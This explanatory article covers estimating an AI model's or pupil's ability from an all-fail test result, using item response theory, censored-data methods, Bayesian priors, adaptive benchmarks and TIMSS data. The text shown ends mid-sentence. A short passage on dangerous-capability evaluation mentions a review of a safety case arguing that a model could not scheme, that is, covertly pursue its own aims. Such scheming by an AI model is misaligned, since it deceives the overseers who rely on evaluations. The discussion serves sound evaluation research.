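# Estimating an AI model's ability when it fails every item in a test

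## What a test shows when nothing is passed

An all-fail result, in which a test taker passes no item, shows that the test taker's ability is below some level but not how far below. Pupils get such results on exams that are too hard for them, and AI models get them on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. Laboratory scientists have the same problem when a quantity is too small for their instruments to measure. Statisticians call such measurements censored, and their methods for handling them also apply to tests.

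Two hypothetical AI models, A and B, attempt the same 20 programming problems and both score 0. Model A has about a 5% chance of solving each problem, so it would solve one on average. Model B's chance is about one in 22,000 per problem. A modest improvement would raise A's score above zero, while B would need a very large one. This difference can't be seen from their scores.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

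Item response theory, a mathematical theory of what happens when people take tests, offers a way to express how far apart A and B are. Many large testing programmes use it to build and score their tests. According to *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020), its main assumption is that a test taker's chance of passing an item depends on only one characteristic of the test taker, their ability, which means whatever the test measures. Real tests don't fully meet this assumption. For example, a history test might mix questions on government, technology and art, but Livingston thinks the theory can still work well enough there.

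Each item has a difficulty, and the theory puts difficulty on the same scale as ability, so that one can be subtracted from the other. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only that difference matters:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta - b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the test taker has a 50% chance of passing the item.

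The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and under the Rasch formula their logarithm is exactly $\theta - b$. A test taker one logit below an item has a 27% chance of passing it. The chance is 12% at two logits below, a little under 5% at three, and about one in 22,000 at ten. So if the 20 programming problems are equally difficult, Model A is three logits below them and Model B is ten below. Far below an item's difficulty, each further logit cuts the chance of passing by nearly two-thirds, but the chance never reaches zero.

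The two-parameter model adds a slope, $a$, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Psychometricians call it discrimination.

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical notes for the research group's index of AI capability, applies this formula to whole benchmarks, replacing the chance of passing one item with a model's expected score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 points on the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

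Estimating ability from a score near zero requires the benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty. By the same formula, a model expected to score 1% on WeirdML is about 57 points below that benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 1% on ARC-AGI is only about 22 points below. These gaps are calculated from the formula and are not Epoch figures.

### Why no best estimate exists

To score a test, the tester uses the formula in reverse, estimating ability from which items the test taker passed and failed. This is usually done with likelihood. The likelihood of a given ability is the probability that a test taker with that ability would produce exactly the observed record. If the items are treated as independent once ability is fixed, the likelihood is the chance of passing each item that was passed and the chance of failing each item that was failed, all multiplied together. The maximum-likelihood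 estimate is the ability for which this product is largest.

de Ayala (2022), in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, works through a five-item test under the Rasch model. The difficulties are −1.90, −0.60, −0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 logits, and the test taker passes the two easiest items and fails the rest. The estimate comes out at −0.84. The table below compares the likelihood of that record with the likelihood of an all-fail result on the same five items. Its percentages are new arithmetic on de Ayala's difficulties, not published figures.

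| Ability (logits) | Likelihood, two easiest items passed | Likelihood, all five items failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| −0.84 | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| −2 | 6.7% | 30% |
| −5 | 0.05% | 93% |
| −10 | almost 0% | 99.95% |

If a model passes two items and fails three, the likelihood has a peak, because a much higher ability would make the failures improbable and a much lower one would make the passes improbable. If the model fails every item, there are no passes for a low ability to make improbable, so the likelihood keeps rising as ability falls.

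The algebra takes two lines. For an all-fail result the likelihood is the product of the chances of failing, and the second line gives the slope of its logarithm:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_i \bigl(1 - P_i(\theta)\bigr)$$

$$\frac{d \ln L}{d\theta} = -\sum_i a_i P_i(\theta)$$

Every $a_i$ and every $P_i$ is positive, so the derivative is negative at every finite ability. A lower ability therefore always fits better, and the likelihood approaches 1 as ability decreases but never reaches it.

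de Ayala gives the Rasch case a more intuitive reading. The best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. At −0.84 the chances of passing the five items are 0.74, 0.44, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.22, which add up to 2, the number passed. For an all-fail result the chances would have to add up to 0, and no finite ability makes them do so. A computer searching for the answer drifts off towards minus infinity.

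A more elaborate model does not give a finite maximum-likelihood estimate either. The two-parameter model takes into account which items a test taker passed as well as how many, but this adds no information when the test taker passed none. The three-parameter model allows for lucky guesses, which lowers the limit that the likelihood approaches, but the likelihood still rises as the assumed ability decreases.

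Wright and Douglas wrote in *Best Procedures For Sample-Free Item Analysis* that when a person fails every item, "we have no evidence that he can succeed at all". Their procedure drops such people from the data before estimation. The textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* describes programs that do the same and print asterisks in place of an ability estimate. Perfect scores cause the same problem at the other end of the scale, and the problem is common when a test is badly matched to the people taking it. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), 323 of 1,000 examinees on a short, easy test had estimates at a boundary of the scale, 298 of them after answering everything correctly. The paper recommends flagging these results and not reporting them as ability levels. Some software does assign a finite estimate to an extreme score, as Linacre explains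 for the program Winsteps in *Extreme scores*, but that estimate depends on an added assumption as well as the person's answers.

Failing every item still gives information about ability, even though it doesn't produce an estimate. In the table, a test taker with an ability of 0 would fail all five items less than once in a hundred tries. An all-fail result is therefore strong evidence against high abilities, but no evidence against low ones.

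### Censored measurements

Water chemists deal with the same one-sided evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Detection Limits Best Practices Guide* (2025) defines censored data as measurements that are too high or too low to quantify accurately but still contain partial information. A detection limit is the lowest concentration that a method can reliably distinguish from zero. In one example, a laboratory tests filtered water for nitrogen with a detection limit of 0.10 milligrams per litre and detects none. The correct entry gives "Not Detected" and the limit, and leaves the field for the measured value blank.

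A zero in that field would be wrong, since the sample may well contain 0.05 milligrams. The EPA accepts an estimate such as half the detection limit but discourages it, because later users may mistake it for a real reading. *Nondetects Data Analysis*, documentation for the statistics program NCSS, cites environmental statistician Dennis Helsel's warning that substituting zero, half the limit, or the limit itself is arbitrary and can bias the analysis.

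A score of 0 out of 20 is a valid count of passes, but as a measurement of ability it is like a laboratory's "Not Detected", which means little without the detection limit. The counterpart of that limit is the number of items and their difficulty, so a report of an all-fail result should include both. A laboratory quotes its limit as a single concentration, whereas the floor of a test, the region of ability in which nearly everyone gets the same lowest score, has no sharp edge. Model A, three logits below its 20 problems, would fail them all in only about 38% of runs, and Model B in 99.9%. Any upper limit on ability drawn from an all-fail result therefore needs a stated level of confidence.

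EPA also excludes samples with known quality problems, such as contamination. Similarly, a model can fail a test item for reasons unrelated to its ability. The AI benchmark *GIM* (2026) treats responses left empty by infrastructure faults as missing data rather than wrong answers.

The tester can also describe the same result by the number of attempts a model needs to get its first success. Suppose that Model A kept receiving fresh problems of equal difficulty until it solved one. After 20 failures, the tester knows only that the first success will come at the 21st attempt or later, so statisticians would call the wait right-censored. They would call the model's ability left-censored, because the tester has an upper limit for it but no lower one. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, $(1-p)^{20}$ is both the likelihood of the all-fail result and the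 probability of waiting longer than 20 attempts. The average wait is $1/p$, or about 21 attempts for Model A and 22,000 for Model B.

This equivalence is useful because medical and industrial researchers have spent decades studying unfinished waits. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers know only that the patient's survival time exceeds the length of the study. In *Nondetects and Data Analysis*, Helsel (2005) takes most of the methods for readings below a detection limit from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that developed around such data.

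AI benchmarks have begun to record waits too. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, up to six attempts at each task and recorded the attempt on which they first succeeded. A task still unsolved after six attempts counted as 7 in the average. On 100 online-shopping tasks, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano, retrying without any memory of its failures, solved 39 and averaged 4.81 attempts. These figures imply that the 61 unsolved tasks contribute 4.27 of the 4.81, and that the solved tasks took fewer than 1.4 attempts on average. Bai and colleagues rightly label the average as censored, since the true average wait could be 5 attempts or 500. The robot benchmark *PhAIL* (2026) instead records an episode without a success as a wait of at least the episode's length.

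### Success rate, ability and distance

People who cite a score of zero may want to know the model's success rate on these items, the ability behind that rate, or how far the model is from succeeding at some harder task. A score of 0 out of 20 can be good evidence about one of these and almost no evidence about another.

The success rate requires the least from the data. Estimating it takes only comparable attempts, not a scale of ability, and a long enough run of failures can show that it is close to zero. Livingston makes the corresponding point about perfect scores. The ability of a test taker who answers everything correctly is high but very uncertain, yet that person would almost certainly do about as well on another test made from the same pool of items. The same reasoning applies to Models A and B, which would both probably score 0 or close to it on another 20 similar problems.

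Estimating ability also requires estimates of the items' difficulties and slopes. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers habitually skip this step and present a benchmark score as a direct measurement of capability, when it is an inference that depends on a theory of what capability is. Success rate and ability can rank models in opposite orders. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) points out that a system that passes 70% of hard items can have a higher ability than one that passes 90% of easy items. When a model fails every item, its success rate gives only an upper limit on its ability.

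The distance to a harder task also depends on that task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Suppose the task lies five logits above the 20 programming problems. Model A must then gain eight logits to have an even chance at it, and Model B fifteen. An all-fail result sets only an upper limit on ability, so it sets only a minimum on the distance. It can also hide improvement. If both models improved by two logits, A would solve about five of the 20 problems, but B would still have a more than 99% chance of scoring 0, and its developers would see no progress even though it had improved as much as A.

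All three questions arise when a developer offers a zero as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The answers can affect whether the model is deployed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An upper limit on ability is suitable evidence here, because the developer needs to show only that the model falls short of the threshold. It is still uncertain whether the limit is low enough, and whether a model that fails the test tasks would also fail to cause the real harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind on the second point. The company had argued that a model could not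 scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims of its own, and the review objects that the argument relied almost entirely on behavioural tests without explaining why such tests suffice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when the true rate of harmful behaviour is low enough, a clean record from any feasible number of trials is not informative evidence of safety.

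## A twenty-item test failed completely

In this example, zero on the ability scale is the difficulty of the 20 programming problems that Models A and B failed, so every item has difficulty 0. Model A has an ability of −3 and Model B has an ability of −10. The slope is 1 throughout. A tester can use a score of 0 out of 20 to calculate which abilities to exclude. All figures for this example are new calculations from published methods, not published findings.

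### The upper bound

A model of ability $\theta$ fails one of these items with probability $1/(1+e^{\theta})$, so it fails all 20 with probability

$$L(\theta) = (1+e^{\theta})^{-20}$$

The upper bound is the ability at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$1+e^{\theta} = 0.05^{-1/20} = 1.1616 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \ln 0.1616 = -1.82$$

A model with an ability of −1.82 has a 13.9% chance of passing each item and would fail all 20 in one run out of 20. Stronger models would do so more rarely, so the tester can exclude abilities above −1.82 at 95% confidence. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the model's ability is below −1.82, because that probability would also depend on how plausible each ability was before the test. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to −1.35.

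The calculation assumes that the slope is known. The bound would be −0.91 with a slope of 2 and −3.65 with a slope of 0.5. The bound is therefore uncertain when the slope is unknown, as it is for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 on the software tasks of the evaluator METR. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If the 20 items were five problems in four wordings each, and a model that failed one wording always failed the other three, the bound would rise to −0.20.

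Twenty more failures on items of the same difficulty lower the bound to −2.55. On long tests the bound is close to $\ln(3/n)$, where $n$ is the number of items, so doubling the number of items lowers it by about 0.7 logits. A tester would need 166 failures in total to lower the bound to −4, and about 66,000 to lower it to Model B's true ability of −10.

### Below the bound

The failures separate high abilities well and low abilities hardly at all.

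| Ability | Chance of passing one item | Chance of failing all 20 | Chance of failing all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | almost 0% |
| −1 | 27% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| −2 | 12% | 8% | 0.6% |
| −3 (Model A) | 4.7% | 38% | 14% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 70% | 48% |
| −6 | 0.25% | 95% | 91% |
| −10 (Model B) | 0.005% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

An all-fail result on 20 items is about 730,000 times as likely at an ability of −4 as at an ability of 0, but only 1.44 times as likely at −10 as at −4. A tester who thought −4 and −10 equally likely before the test should therefore raise the probability of −10 only slightly, from 50% to 59%.

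### Forcing a finite estimate

Maximum likelihood chooses the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. For a model that fails 20 equally difficult items, this gives $0 = 20P(\theta)$, which no finite ability satisfies. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model* (Robitzsch, 2021) describes two fixes, which are to replace the zero on the left with a small positive number or to add a penalty for extreme abilities on the right.

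The usual small number is half a point. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, justifies it by pointing out that raw scores come in whole points, so a test taker whose expected score is below 0.5 will normally score 0. The highest ability that fits this description has an expected score of exactly 0.5, or a 2.5% chance of passing each item:

$$\theta = \ln\frac{0.025}{0.975} = -3.66$$

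Wright mentions that a third and a quarter of a point are also commonly used. These give estimates of −4.08 and −4.37, and the test result provides no reason to prefer one fraction over another.

Other methods on Wright's list start from the estimates for low scores above zero. One pass out of 20 gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of −2.94, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 1.03. One point changes a Rasch estimate by roughly the square of its standard error, so going from one pass to none lowers the estimate to −4.00. Wright also suggests extending the curve through the estimates for one, two and three passes, which gives −3.98. A third argument is that a zero should be treated separately only if it is significantly worse than a score of one, which requires a gap of 1.65 standard errors and gives −4.64.

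The tester can instead choose the ability at which an all-fail result has a 50% chance, which is −3.34. This uses the equation for the upper bound, with 50% in place of 5%. The tester can also add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, both on items of difficulty 0. The record then becomes one pass out of 22, which gives an estimate of −3.04. Wright's two remaining methods need a group of test takers, because they choose the missing values to fit the group's distribution of abilities.

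Wright considers most of the differences between these methods "hair-splitting" and finds the adjusted score robust. Linacre explains that the program Winsteps uses it, first estimating everyone except the extreme scorers and then reinstating the extreme scorers with slightly adjusted scores. But Wright also offers a rule of thumb that the estimate for a zero should be at least one logit below the estimate for a score of one, and more than 1.2 logits below it only with convincing justification. In this example, the estimate should therefore fall between −3.94 and −4.14 unless a lower value can be justified. The third-of-a-point estimate satisfies the rule, but the half-point estimate breaks it because it is only 0.72 logits below the estimate for a score of one.

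All of Wright's methods assume that testers give someone a test only if they think it is relevant to that person, so a zero implies an ability "only slightly out of the measurement range of the test". This assumption is reasonable for a pupil who sits an exam meant for their own school year, but much weaker for an AI benchmark, because a developer can run the same hard benchmark on every model it has, including very weak ones. Each of the methods above puts Model B more than five logits too high.

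### Weighted likelihood

Warm developed weighted likelihood to reduce the bias in maximum-likelihood estimates from short tests. The correction derived in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory* removes the largest part of that bias and, as a by-product, gives a finite estimate for a zero score. Verhelst and Magis (2016) proved in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* that this estimate is always finite, including under the two- and three-parameter models.

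For 20 equal Rasch items with no passes, Warm's correction adds one term to the equation:

$$0 - 20P + \frac{1-2P}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{0.5}{21}, \qquad \theta = \ln\frac{0.5}{20.5} = -3.71$$

This amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to the record. J. B. S. Haldane proposed the same adjustment to a proportion in 1956, also to reduce bias (dexterities blog, 2020).

When the model passes at least one item, the correction is small. Linacre notes in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures* that it usually moves the maximum-likelihood estimate by less than the standard error. For one pass out of 20, it moves the estimate by 0.38 logits, and the standard error is 1.03. When the model passes no items, the maximum-likelihood estimate is minus infinity, so the finite estimate comes entirely from the correction.

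Robitzsch notes that weighted likelihood is equivalent to a Bayesian estimate with Jeffreys' prior, which is calculated from the test items. The method therefore makes an assumption about ability even though the tester doesn't choose a prior. For these 20 items, Jeffreys' prior peaks at an ability of 0, whoever takes the test.

### Estimates from a prior

A Bayesian tester states a prior openly and combines it with the likelihood. The result is the posterior, the distribution of plausible abilities after the test. The posterior mode is its peak and the posterior mean is its average. With a normal, or bell-shaped, prior centred on 0 with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mode satisfies

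$$-\frac{\theta}{\sigma^2} = 20P(\theta)$$

The left side is the prior's pull towards 0, and the right side is the downward push from the 20 failures. The ability estimate is −2.13 with a prior standard deviation of 1, −3.18 with 2 and −3.83 with 3. A flat prior gives no estimate. The likelihood stays close to 1 however low the ability, so the posterior would spread over an endless range.

The table also shows how well each estimate fits the test result.

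| Method | Estimate | Chance of failing all 20 at that ability |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mode, prior SD 1 | −2.13 | 11% |
| Posterior mean, prior SD 1 | −2.21 | 13% |
| One imaginary pass and one failure | −3.04 | 39% |
| Posterior mode, prior SD 2 | −3.18 | 44% |
| Even chance of an all-fail result | −3.34 | 50% |
| Half a point | −3.66 | 60% |
| Weighted likelihood | −3.71 | 62% |
| Posterior mode, prior SD 3 | −3.83 | 65% |
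| Step down from one pass | −4.00 | 69% |
| Quarter of a point | −4.37 | 78% |
| Posterior mean, prior SD 3 | −4.49 | 80% |
| Significantly below one pass | −4.64 | 82% |

The estimates span 2.5 logits, and we can't tell from the test result which is right, because failing all twenty items would be unsurprising at any of them. The tester's choices affect the estimate more than extra data would. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 lowers the mode by 1.70 logits. The tester would need about 87 more failed items to lower the half-point estimate by as much.

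Using a narrow prior only for zero scores, and maximum likelihood for the rest, can rank a model that passed nothing above one that passed an item. In this example, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a mode of −2.13 for the model that failed every item, while the maximum-likelihood estimate for a model that passed one item is −2.94. *Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) examined this problem with simulations and data from a school test. When the prior's standard deviation was 4 or more, posterior modes placed pupils who failed every item below those with one correct answer, and below the difficulty of the items they had seen. Using the same prior for every score also avoids the reversal, because the model that passed one item then gets −1.81, which is above −2.13.

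A prior is more useful when it contains information about the test taker. The international school survey TIMSS, for example, builds its priors partly from pupils' background data.

### What adaptive tests of language models use

An adaptive test re-estimates ability after every answer and uses the estimate to choose the next item, so it needs a finite estimate even when a model fails the first several items. Recent adaptive tests of language models mostly get one from a prior. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses the posterior mode. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to safety tests, with a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) also puts a standard normal prior on ability. *SkillEval*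 (2026), which estimates a profile of several skills, uses a normal prior and starts each new model at the prior's mean.

Others use the posterior mean. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it with a standard normal prior in a medical test of 38 models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use it during the test, but they use weighted likelihood to calculate reference abilities from the full set of items.

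Some researchers choose much wider priors. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (*Agent Psychometrics*, 2026) test coding agents with a prior whose standard deviation is 3, and compare it with a prior centred on the ability they predict from the agent's components. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, 2026) centre the prior on the median item difficulty and use a standard deviation of 5.

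On the 20-item test, the posterior mode would be −2.13 with Spagliardi and colleagues' prior and −4.67 with Balkır and colleagues' prior. Spagliardi and colleagues' formula would give a standard error of only 0.59 for the estimate of −2.13, but Model B's ability is 13 standard errors below that estimate. The small standard error is valid only if the prior is right.

A standard normal prior is easier to defend when the unit of the scale is the spread of abilities in a population that includes the test taker. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the item difficulties come from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. A prior that suits another student from the same courses may not suit a small language model.

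Priors are usually harmless because enough answers outweigh them. Ge and colleagues held out 30 agents and compared the running estimates with the agents' abilities on the full coding benchmark. With the informed prior, the average error started at 0.79. Random task selection with the wide prior needed about 10 tasks to reach that level, and the methods had converged by about 40 tasks. *Simplicity Above Elegance*, a 2026 simulation study, found that prior-based estimates eventually reach their expected large-sample behaviour, but much more slowly than maximum or weighted likelihood estimates.

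When a model fails every item, however, a longer test doesn't bring the estimates from different priors closer together. The gap between the posterior modes for prior standard deviations of 1 and 3 is 1.70 logits after 20 failures, 1.75 after 40 and 1.83 after 200. The gap persists because more failures lower both estimates, and there is no pass to stop the wider prior's estimate from falling further.

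The choice of estimator can matter even with thousands of items. When Li and colleagues estimated the reference abilities on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, with the posterior mean instead of weighted likelihood, the average error of their most precise adaptive test fell from 0.157 to 0.087. They also excluded the weakest 0.1% of models when estimating item difficulties, because records with almost no passes made those estimates unstable.

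### One easier item

Suppose the tester adds one easier anchor item, of difficulty −3, to the original 20. If the model fails this item too, the result is still all-fail, but the upper bound drops from −1.82 to −2.31:

$$(1+e^{\theta})^{-20}\,(1+e^{\theta+3})^{-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = -2.31$$

The tester would need about 12 more failures on items of difficulty 0 to lower the bound by the same amount. A model with ability in this range would probably pass the easy item, so a failure on it is more surprising than a failure on a hard one.

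If the model passes the easy item, the likelihood has a peak, at the ability where the expected number of passes is 1:

$$20P(\theta) + P(\theta+3) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = -3.46$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate for the record with one pass has a standard error of 1.10, so a rough 95% interval runs from −5.6 to −1.3. The interval is wide, but it has a lower end, which a record of only failures could not give, however long it was. The estimate also depends less on the prior than it does when every item is failed. If the tester widens the prior's standard deviation to 10, the posterior mode for the all-fail record falls to −5.83, while the mode for the record with one pass is −3.42, close to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

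Several moderately easy items are safer than one trivial item, because a model can fail even a trivial item if it misreads the required answer format or the test software breaks. Without such accidents, a failure on an item of difficulty −10 would lower the bound to −7.07. If accidents cause a failure 5% of the time on that item, the bound falls only to −5.06. The same accident rate barely matters for the item of difficulty −3, where it moves the bound from −2.31 to −2.27. Multiple-choice items have the opposite problem, because a model can pass them by guessing.

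### Test information

The value of the easy item can be calculated with Fisher information, which measures how precisely an item locates a test taker of a given ability. For an item with slope $a$ and pass probability $P$, the information is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total. Balkır and colleagues explain that an item is most informative when its outcome is most uncertain, at a 50% chance of passing, and almost uninformative when the outcome is nearly certain. With a slope of 1, one item can contribute at most 0.25.

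At the estimate of −3.46, the model has a 3% chance of passing each hard item and a 39% chance of passing the easy one. Each hard item contributes 0.03 and the easy item 0.24, as much as eight hard items. The advantage of the easy item grows as ability falls:

| Ability | Information from 20 items of difficulty 0 | Information from one item of difficulty −3 | Standard error, 20 items | Standard error, all 21 items |
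|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.93 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| −3 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| −4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| −5 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2.74 | 2.05 |
| −6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.50 | 3.25 |

The extra item adds almost no information about a model at −1, but for a model at −6 it adds almost as much as the other 20 items together. To reach a standard error of 0.5 for a model at −3.5, the tester could add 15 items of difficulty −3 or 121 items of difficulty 0.

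Information is an average over all the records a test taker might produce, including those with passes. Model A's standard error of 1.05 on the original test therefore doesn't apply to an all-fail record.

An item of difficulty −3 provides little information about Model B's ability, because the model's chance of passing it is only about one in 1,100. To estimate the ability of a model that weak, the tester needs items of difficulty near −10, or a series of progressively easier items that ends close to the model's ability. An adaptive test does this automatically by choosing the most informative item at the current ability estimate. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag by raising a model's ability from −7 to 7, the most informative items changed from very easy to very difficult.

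But an adaptive test can only use the items in its bank. The easiest of the 2,815 questions in Zheng and colleagues' medical test has a difficulty of −1.11. If that question has a slope of 1, a model with an ability of −4 would have about a 5% chance of answering it correctly.

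## Students scored too low to estimate in TIMSS 2023

A test can also have too few easy items for much of a country's school population. TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, has compared students' achievement across countries since 1995, and it reports how many students in each country scored too low to measure. According to TIMSS's *Average Achievement (Grade 8)*, the 2023 eighth-grade mathematics test had 204 items. Each student got a booklet with a fraction of the items, some of which also appeared in other booklets. Item response theory places all the students on one scale, where 500 is the average of the countries that took part in 1995 and 100 points is the standard deviation.

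### The reporting rule

TIMSS classes a student's achievement as "too low for estimation" if the student did no better than they could have by guessing on the multiple-choice items. When more than 15% of a country's students are in this category, TIMSS flags the country's average with reservations about its reliability. When more than 25% are, TIMSS describes the average as not reliably measured.

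The table combines 2023 eighth-grade mathematics figures from TIMSS's *Percentages of Students with Mathematics Achievement Too Low for Estimation* and *Average Mathematics Achievement and Scale Score Distributions* (2024).

| Country | Too low for estimation | Zero points | Average share of items correct | Average share of items unanswered | Published average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 63% | 13% | 12% | 33% | 263 |
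| Kuwait | 20% | 1% | 24% | 11% | 399 |
| Brazil | 18% | 5% | 21% | 10% | 378 |
| Morocco | 14% | 3% | 22% | 10% | 378 |
| Singapore | 1% | 0% | 67% | 1% | 605 |

Half of the students in Côte d'Ivoire earned at least one point but still did no better than guessing. Counting only zero scores would miss all of them. In Kuwait, it would miss about 19 of every 20 students who did no better than guessing. It would also put some countries in the wrong order. Jordan had a larger share of students with zero points than Kuwait (3% against 1%) but a smaller share who did no better than guessing (13% against 20%).

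Côte d'Ivoire was the only country where more than 25% of students scored too low to estimate. TIMSS lists its average below a line at the bottom of the results table and leaves it out of the international average. Brazil, Iran, Kuwait, South Africa and the Palestinian National Authority exceeded 15% and were flagged. Morocco, at 14%, was not flagged, although its average was the same as Brazil's. The thresholds are conventions, and reliability doesn't drop suddenly at 15%.

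The share of students who score too low to estimate depends on how well the test suits the population. In eighth-grade mathematics, every country whose students averaged less than 30% correct had at least 10% of students scoring too low, and every country with a higher average had fewer. The fourth-grade figures, in TIMSS's *Percentages of Students with Mathematics Achievement Too Low for Estimation*, show the same pattern within Kuwait, whose fourth-graders averaged 43% correct on their own test, with only 9% scoring too low. No country exceeded 25% in fourth-grade mathematics, and only Brazil and Iran exceeded 15%.

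### Why guessing raises the floor

A student who knows nothing can still pass a multiple-choice item by luck. The three-parameter model allows for this by adding a guessing parameter, $c$, to the slope and difficulty. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) writes the formula as

$$P(\text{pass}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

As ability falls, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the chance of passing approaches $c$. Testers usually assume that $c$ is close to one divided by the number of answer options (*Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilitie*, 2026), which is 25% for a four-option item.

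Suppose a test has 20 four-option items, all with difficulty 0, slope 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25. The figures for this example are new calculations. A student with an ability of −3 gets 5.7 items right on average, and a student at −10 gets 5.0. On 20 open-answer items of the same difficulty and slope, they would average 0.95 and 0.001. The floor of the multiple-choice test is therefore around five correct answers. A score of zero would be unusual even for the weakest student, because someone guessing blindly on all 20 items gets them all wrong only 0.3% of the time.

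On the multiple-choice items, a score of five or lower gives no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, just as failing every open-answer item does, because the expected score is above five at every finite ability. Six correct answers give an estimate of −2.64, while five give minus infinity. The tester can still calculate an upper bound. A student with an ability of −0.97 would score five or lower 5% of the time, so a score of five excludes higher abilities at 95% confidence. Failing all 20 open-answer items puts the upper bound lower, at −1.82, because students can't get those items right by guessing.

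Guessing also makes results at the floor harder to recognise. A record with no passes is easy to spot, but five passes and 15 failures produced by guessing look like an ordinary low score. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* found this problem in a related statistical model whose ability scale has a lowest point. Once the statistical model allowed for guessing, unremarkable answer patterns received the lowest possible ability, so testers could no longer find these cases by looking for extreme patterns. TIMSS compares students' scores with what guessing would produce, which identifies students whom a search for zeros would miss.

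TIMSS now uses the three-parameter model less. *TIMSS 2023 Achievement Scaling Implementation* (Fishbein, Yin and Bezirhan) explains that the guessing parameter is hard to estimate, especially for easy items, and that the model can produce infinite ability estimates even for students with some right and some wrong answers. TIMSS kept the model for multiple-choice items from 2019 but first fitted the new ones without a guessing parameter, adding it only where the simpler model fitted badly. None of the new eighth-grade mathematics items needed it.

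Students still guess when the model has no guessing parameter. In the 20-item example, such a model would give a student with five correct answers an ability of −1.10 if the item difficulties stayed the same. This estimate is finite only because the model counts lucky guesses as evidence of ability. In practice, the fitted slopes and difficulties would partly account for guessing, so the error could be smaller.

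SCOPE's *It is time to examine low performance in learning assessments*, an article from UNESCO's education monitoring team, reports Martin Gustafsson's analysis of primary-school results. In Kuwait, 34% of students scored zero on 12 questions that required written answers, while only 3% scored zero on 15 multiple-choice questions. After adjusting for guessing, Gustafsson estimated that about 25% of students had achievement too low to measure on the multiple-choice part.

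Even the 3% is more than blind guessing would produce. If each question had four options and every student guessed on all 15, only 1.3% would score zero. Some students must have left questions blank or chosen wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A zero on a multiple-choice test therefore depends partly on whether the student was willing to guess. This may help explain why 13% of students scored zero in Côte d'Ivoire, where students left a third of the items unanswered on average.

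### How TIMSS assigns scores below the floor

Students below the guessing line still get scores. TIMSS gives every student five plausible values in each subject, which are random draws from a distribution of abilities the student might have. *TIMSS Achievement Scaling Methodology* (Bezirhan and von Davier, 2024) describes how TIMSS builds that distribution.

TIMSS first estimates the items' slopes and difficulties from many countries' data together. Then, separately for each country, it fits a regression that predicts ability from background information, such as students' answers to a questionnaire. Because there are so many questions, it condenses the answers into a smaller set of variables. For each student, the regression gives an expected ability $\mu(z)$, where $z$ is the student's background data, and TIMSS assumes that actual abilities follow a normal distribution around it. This is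 the student's prior. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the student's answers, $x$, gives the posterior:

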